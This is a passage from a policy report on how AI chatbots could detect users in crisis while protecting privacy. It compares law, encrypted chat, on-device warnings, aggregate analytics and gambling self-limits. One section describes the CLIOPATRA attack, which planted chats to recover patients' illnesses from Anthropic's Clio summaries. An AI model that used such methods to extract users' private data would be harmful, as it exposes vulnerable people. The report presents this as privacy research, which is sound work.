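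Private companies can use this ground, so it could cover an AI assistant. Everyone under 18 counts as vulnerable. An adult counts only if the company has reasonable cause to suspect that they need care and support, are suffering harm or at risk of it, and can't protect themselves because of those needs. A company normally has no reason to suspect any of this until its software has scanned the adult's messages. The ground therefore supports acting on a flag much better than it supports scanning everyone to produce one. A company could try to argue that it covers scanning too, because the definition includes protecting a type of person as well as a particular individual.

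The new ground also doesn't remove the special protection for health data, so a company that infers suicide risk needs a separate exception. The closest one, in the Data Protection Act 2018, defines an adult at risk in almost the same way as the new ground. It applies only if the person can't consent, the company can't reasonably be expected to get consent, or asking for consent would undermine the person's protection. The use of the data must also be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

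This could cover a brief intervention with a teenager who might hide the danger if the company asked first. It is a poor basis for monitoring every adult, because an assistant can easily ask its users whether they want to be monitored.

The ICO began consulting on guidance about the new ground in August 2025. The ICO has accepted credit-data sharing for gambling checks, but this is little help to an AI company, because an inferred mental illness is health data, unlike a loan default.

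### Canada's separate question

In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec published the results of a joint investigation into ChatGPT. They found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws when it trained its early models. The company had collected too much personal information, possibly including health conditions, without valid consent, and hadn't given everyone an effective way to see, correct or delete their data.

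The regulators disagreed about whether OpenAI had since done enough. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved, but the British Columbia and Alberta regulators considered it unresolved because their consent rules are different, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*. Quebec's regulator also left the question of consent unresolved.

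Parts of the investigation are relevant to crisis monitoring, though that wasn't its subject. The regulators found that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without rules for deleting data, though it has since introduced them. OpenAI also agreed to warn people who use ChatGPT without logging in that it may review their chats, and to advise them not to share sensitive information. That is good privacy advice, but crisis detection works only if people do share such information.

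paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026) reports that when the findings came out, the federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said the Tumbler Ridge shooting raised "a separate issue" of what duty companies should have to disclose risks to the authorities. He thought Parliament might take it up.

The government introduced an online safety bill a month later, on 10 June. It would set safety requirements for AI chatbots as well as social media, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* reports that chatbot companies would need crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. They would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting people in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting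 online harms and AI chatbots*.

The government introduced a separate privacy bill at around the same time, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*. Canada can therefore settle in advance how its safety and privacy rules fit together, a question American states have mostly left to companies and courts.

It isn't yet clear whether it will. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but he may have meant either Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). A parliamentary committee was still holding hearings on the bill in early December. Geist told the committee that the bill leaves many issues to later regulations (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*).

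Requiring companies to publish their reporting thresholds would let users know what might be reported before they confide in an assistant. But unless the law or the regulations also limit those thresholds, one company could report almost nobody and another could call the police about every user who mentions suicide, and both would comply as long as they published their thresholds.

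## How much protection is possible with less monitoring?

The chatbot laws in California, New York and Oregon require companies to refer users who may be suicidal to a crisis service. A company can do this without storing the conversation or letting its staff read it, and some products already work this way. Gambling companies have for years used a different approach, letting customers set limits on themselves before a problem develops.

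### Responding without keeping a record

Suppose the midnight user asks whether anyone would notice if they disappeared. The assistant asks if they are thinking about suicide and shows a helpline number. When they close the chat, the company deletes everything, so there is nothing for a lawyer or an advertiser to request later.

An assistant without a memory can respond to an explicit statement as well as any other assistant. But it couldn't connect the remark with the lost rent or the skipped dinner from earlier chats, as OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to do. The assistant would also miss most dependence, though a company can train a model to encourage human contact without knowing which users need it.

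A company may not be free to keep its promise to delete chats. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to retain chats that it would normally have deleted, so users are safer if the company never has a readable copy.

### Chats the company can't read

In May 2026, Meta launched Incognito Chat for private conversations with AI. Not even Meta can read them, according to the company's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*.

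*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains how Meta's system works. The user's phone requests cryptographic proof of which software the server is running, and sends nothing if the proof doesn't match the version Meta has made public. The phone then encrypts the message with a temporary key and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the sender's identity from Meta's systems. A sealed area of the server's chips decrypts the message, runs the model, encrypts the reply and wipes its memory.

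Confer, a chatbot from the founder of the messaging app Signal, uses similar hardware (heise online, *Confer*). Other ways of hiding messages from whoever runs the model either make the answers worse or are several orders of magnitude slower (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025, *Mind the Trust Gap*).

Two security firms have examined Meta's technology, which it first used to summarise WhatsApp messages. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, and Meta fixed those eight before release. NCC Group warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta not colluding with the relay company. Christakis and Swire conclude that the protection is real but can be broken, and researchers have found weaknesses in this kind of hardware before.

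The drawback is that nobody at Meta can step in. The model can still refuse dangerous requests, and WhatsApp's head told reporters that it will steer users towards helpful information, according to WRTV's *WhatsApp rolls out incognito AI chats to protect user privacy*. But staff can review a message only if the user reports it. Meta's planned referrals to emergency services presumably can't cover these chats, so a user who fears a police visit can switch to Incognito Chat. If that user would otherwise have told no one, getting a helpline number there is an improvement.

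The sealed software could send a short alert to a friend the user had named in advance. But no reviewer could check the alert first, and with the classifier assumed earlier, seven out of eight alerts would be wrong. The assistant could instead ask the user's permission to show the conversation to a person, which would probably be better.

### Detection on the user's own device

Apple's Communication Safety checks photos and videos for nudity or gore on the child's own phone or computer. If it detects any, it blurs the picture, warns the child and suggests ways to get help, such as messaging a trusted adult. Apple receives neither the picture nor any sign that the software detected something. The feature is on by default for under-18s, and adults can switch on a similar warning for themselves.

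Apple had planned to involve parents more. MacRumors (2021) reported that parents would be able to opt in to a notification if a child under 13 viewed a blurred photo. Apple later dropped the notifications. Now, if parents have set a passcode, they must enter it before a child under 13 can view the picture. Parents therefore find out if the child asks to see it, but a frightened child who closes it and says nothing gets no help from them.

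The design also makes the software hard to evaluate. Apple can't count how many warnings children see in ordinary use, let alone how many are wrong.

An AI company could run its suicide classifier on the user's phone too, but the message still has to reach a server to get a reply. The company would still have the user's words, but not the label "possible suicide risk". This would be a modest gain in privacy, because there would be no list of flagged users for anyone to demand. The gain would be much larger if the server were also sealed so that the company couldn't read the messages.

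Detection on the device is more promising for dependence and money, because the phone could store months of history without sending it anywhere. It could detect that someone's late-night use had doubled since the spring, or that their payments to betting sites had passed a limit they had set, and alert only them. But nobody would follow up if they ignored the warning, and a controlling partner who picked up the phone could read it.

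### Studying harm in totals

A company that doesn't read conversations still needs to find out whether its assistant is failing people. Anthropic has a tool for this called Clio, which it recently renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation in a sample and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
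3. Another model writes a title and a short description for each group, again without private details.
4. A final automated check removes any group whose description still reveals something private.

Staff see only the descriptions and totals. On nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

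Anthropic has used Clio to find the kinds of conversation that its safety classifiers flag too often or too rarely. A company could learn this way that its suicide banner keeps appearing on crime fiction, without anyone reading a user's writing. Totals can't directly help a particular user, because they don't show who needs help. But the company can sometimes trace a group of conversations back to the accounts involved. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam, and banned them.

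The results also need careful interpretation. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", and that the model will name a problem in every conversation if researchers ask it to. These errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations.

### Can totals identify someone?

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could learn a person's illness from Clio's descriptions by planting chats. The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, and the patients were invented. The attacker knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom. In samples of about 1,000 chats, the attack recovered the illness from up to 65% of the patients' chats with almost no wrong answers. When Clio ran on Claude models, as it does at Anthropic,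 the figure was 17%. With 100,000 chats it fell to 2%, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Clio's automated privacy check caught none of the 163 leaks the researchers tested it on.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. An attacker wouldn't know when to plant the chats, which would then have to be picked in random sampling and pass a human review. A team at Imperial College London also spent two weeks trying to identify users from data that Anthropic was about to publish, and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic now lets outside researchers design studies, so those researchers or people they know could have the motive and inside knowledge. Anthropic seems right that the risk to an ordinary user is small. But 2% of a large sample of people discussing suicide could be a lot of people, which is a good reason to publish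 data only on large groups. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes.

*Urania* (2025) describes a similar tool, built by Google researchers, with a mathematical privacy guarantee. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results look nearly the same with or without any one conversation. Roughly, adding a conversation can make a given result at most *e*^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Annamalai and colleagues tested Urania with ε = 25, which allows a result to become 72 billion times as likely. That formal guarantee is almost meaningless, but the attack's accuracy still fell from 100% to 48% on Claude models.

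The noise makes the results less useful, and it tends to obscure rare topics most, which is a problem for studying crises. Urania also protects each conversation separately, so someone who writes about an illness every night gets less protection than someone who mentions it once. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes another Google system, in which the guarantee covers each user and sealed hardware computes the totals.

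### Limits that people set for themselves

Self-imposed limits don't need a classifier, because the person decides in advance what should happen and the company carries it out. Gamstop, a British service, lets people bar themselves from all licensed gambling websites for six months to five years. Gamstop (2026) reported in July that 614,738 people were excluded, more than half of them for the full five years. Registrations in the first half of the year were 16% higher than a year earlier.

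In an evaluation by the research company Ipsos, 75% of Gamstop users had stopped gambling online and almost half had stopped gambling altogether, according to SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025). These figures probably overstate Gamstop's effect, because people register when they want to stop, and some would have stopped without it. About 8% of users had bet with unlicensed operators, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025). Some of these sites advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos".

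Gamstop collects much less data than a system that monitors every bet, and a licensed company needs to learn only that it must turn a person away. But Gamstop's list of 614,738 people who are trying not to gamble would still be valuable to an illegal casino.

Far fewer people set spending limits. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes an analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers, of whom only 1.31% had chosen one. In another study, 0.71% of Australian gamblers who received a message about limits set one, compared with 0.08% of those who received no message.

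### Do the people most at risk enrol least?

A common objection to voluntary tools is that careful people use them and people in trouble don't. The data only partly support this. In a randomised trial, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, found that customers who set a limit without a prompt lost more than those who set none. Most people who exclude themselves from gambling are also in psychological distress when they do it, according to a review cited in *Who chooses to enroll in a new national gambling self-exclusion system?*

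But *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* reports that people with a gambling disorder underuse self-exclusion. One gambler interviewed for *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences* said he "wasn't strong enough to self-exclude". He took breaks from one company but ended up gambling with another.

These findings are compatible. Suppose 300 of 10,000 customers are at risk, and 10% of those 300 set a limit, compared with 1% of everyone else. At-risk customers would make up nearly a quarter of those who set a limit, but 270 of the 300 would have no protection.

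### Asking everyone at sign-up

Ivanova and colleagues tested whether prompts lead more gamblers to set deposit limits. A gambling company in Finland's Åland Islands randomly assigned new customers to see a prompt during registration, before their first deposit, after it, or not at all. The analysis covered 4,328 people who mainly played online slots. Without a prompt, 6.5% set a limit, compared with 45.0% of those prompted during registration, 38.8% of those prompted before their first deposit and 21.9% of those prompted after it.

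Over the next 90 days, however, the prompted customers lost about as much as the others, even among the most active tenth. They could choose any limit, and nearly a third of those who set one at registration later raised or removed it. They could also gamble elsewhere.

Britain introduced a similar rule on 31 October 2025. *Changes to customer-led tools* (Williams, 2025) explains that gambling companies must prompt new customers to set a limit before their first deposit, present setting one as the default, and ask customers to confirm their choice if they decline. The trial suggests that many more people will set limits, but it gives little reason to expect them to lose less money.

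Compulsory limits may work better. Norway's state gambling company introduced a monthly cap on losses, and four-fifths of surveyed customers liked it, according to *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*. Very few gambled elsewhere after reaching their limits. But a compulsory cap is paternalistic, and it could drive the heaviest gamblers to unregulated sites.

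An AI company could ask every new user at sign-up whether they want to name a contact or set a nightly cut-off. This could raise enrolment in Trusted Contact several times over, though choosing a friend takes more thought than typing in €50, and the friend has to accept.

Time limits need more care. In *'Out of sight, out of mind'*, a German gambler describes a compulsory five-minute break as time to go to the toilet or get something to eat. Other gamblers valued a 24-hour ban as an emergency brake. An assistant that locked a user out for 24 hours could cut off the only conversation they were having about suicide, so it should still respond to a crisis during a ban. Someone who bars themselves from ChatGPT can also switch to Claude, whereas Gamstop covers all licensed gambling sites.

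Even a voluntary limit reveals something about the person who sets it. In *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior*, a Norwegian study, the size of the limit people set in 2021 predicted how heavily they gambled in 2023. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that companies could use signs such as a raised limit to find customers who need help, but a marketing team could use the same information to find its best prospects.

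### Restricting what monitoring can become

A company that monitors its users can store flags where its marketing and training teams can't reach them. RTM's bookmaker did the opposite and used its detailed records of a gambler to sell to him. Keeping the flags separate barely reduces users' protection, because the staff who handle a crisis don't need to know which advertisements someone clicked on.

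Deleting data quickly reduces protection somewhat. If flags expire after a week, the company can't see a change that takes two months. It could keep a weekly total of hours instead of the messages, which would show that use had doubled without revealing what the user wrote. It could also keep a flag for a few days if it led to a banner and longer if it led to a call to a relative. A court can suspend deletion only for data the company hasn't already erased.

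The company should also tell users about each flag that led to more than a banner, including what the software concluded and who saw it. A novelist could then explain that the overdose was fictional and ask the company to delete the label. An appeal can't undo a call to a user's brother, so the company should also tell him that it made a mistake. The drawback is that some users will learn from these notices which words to avoid.

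Finally, the company can publish how many flags it raised, how many its reviewers rejected and how many notices it sent. These records can also help it adjust its software, as they did for school officials in Lawrence, Kansas. To learn about outcomes, it could ask contacts whether an alert was warranted and whether it helped.

Missed cases are harder to count because they produce no flag. A company could invite a random sample of users to fill in a confidential questionnaire about suicidal thoughts and compare the answers with its flags. Phang and colleagues made a similar comparison for emotional reliance, between some ChatGPT users' survey answers and the results of automated classifiers. People who hide their distress might also decline the questionnaire, so the estimate would probably be too low. It would still be far more informative than the number of referrals.

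### Four designs for the same assistant

Suppose an assistant came in four versions. One keeps no history, one uses software on the user's phone to show warnings, one can alert a contact the user has named, and one continuously scores every account for signs of harm. Nobody seems to have compared such versions directly, so these ratings are rough.

| Design | Crisis | Dependence | Financial harm | What the provider learns | What it can miss |
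|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | Fair: responds at once to clear statements | Poor | Poor, unless the user mentions it | Nothing that lasts beyond the chat | Hints spread over several chats |
| On-device warning | Fair: also works at once, but nobody follows up | Fair: can compare months of use | Fair; better with bank data on the phone | No flags, but it has the chats unless the server is sealed | People who ignore the warning |
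| Opt-in contact | Good for those who enrol | Poor, unless the user asks for alerts about it | Poor, unless the user asks for alerts about it | Flagged conversations and the contact's details | Everyone who hasn't named a contact |
| Continuous account scoring | Fair: connects hints, but with many false alarms | Fair: sees changes in use, but not life outside the chat | Fair; better with a linked bank account | A running record of every user's apparent state | People who hide the signs or stop confiding |

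Continuous scoring has a smaller advantage than its access to data suggests. Hours of use are a weak indicator of whether someone is withdrawing from other people, and software on a phone could track them without sending the data to the company. Scoring's main advantage is that the company can act when the user won't.

The other three designs also work together. An assistant could forget each chat by default, leave longer-term tracking to the phone, and invite every new user to name a contact. This combination would still fail someone who only drops hints, has named nobody and dismisses every warning. Account scoring might flag that person, along with many who are fine, but the company would still need a way to help someone who has turned down every offer so far.
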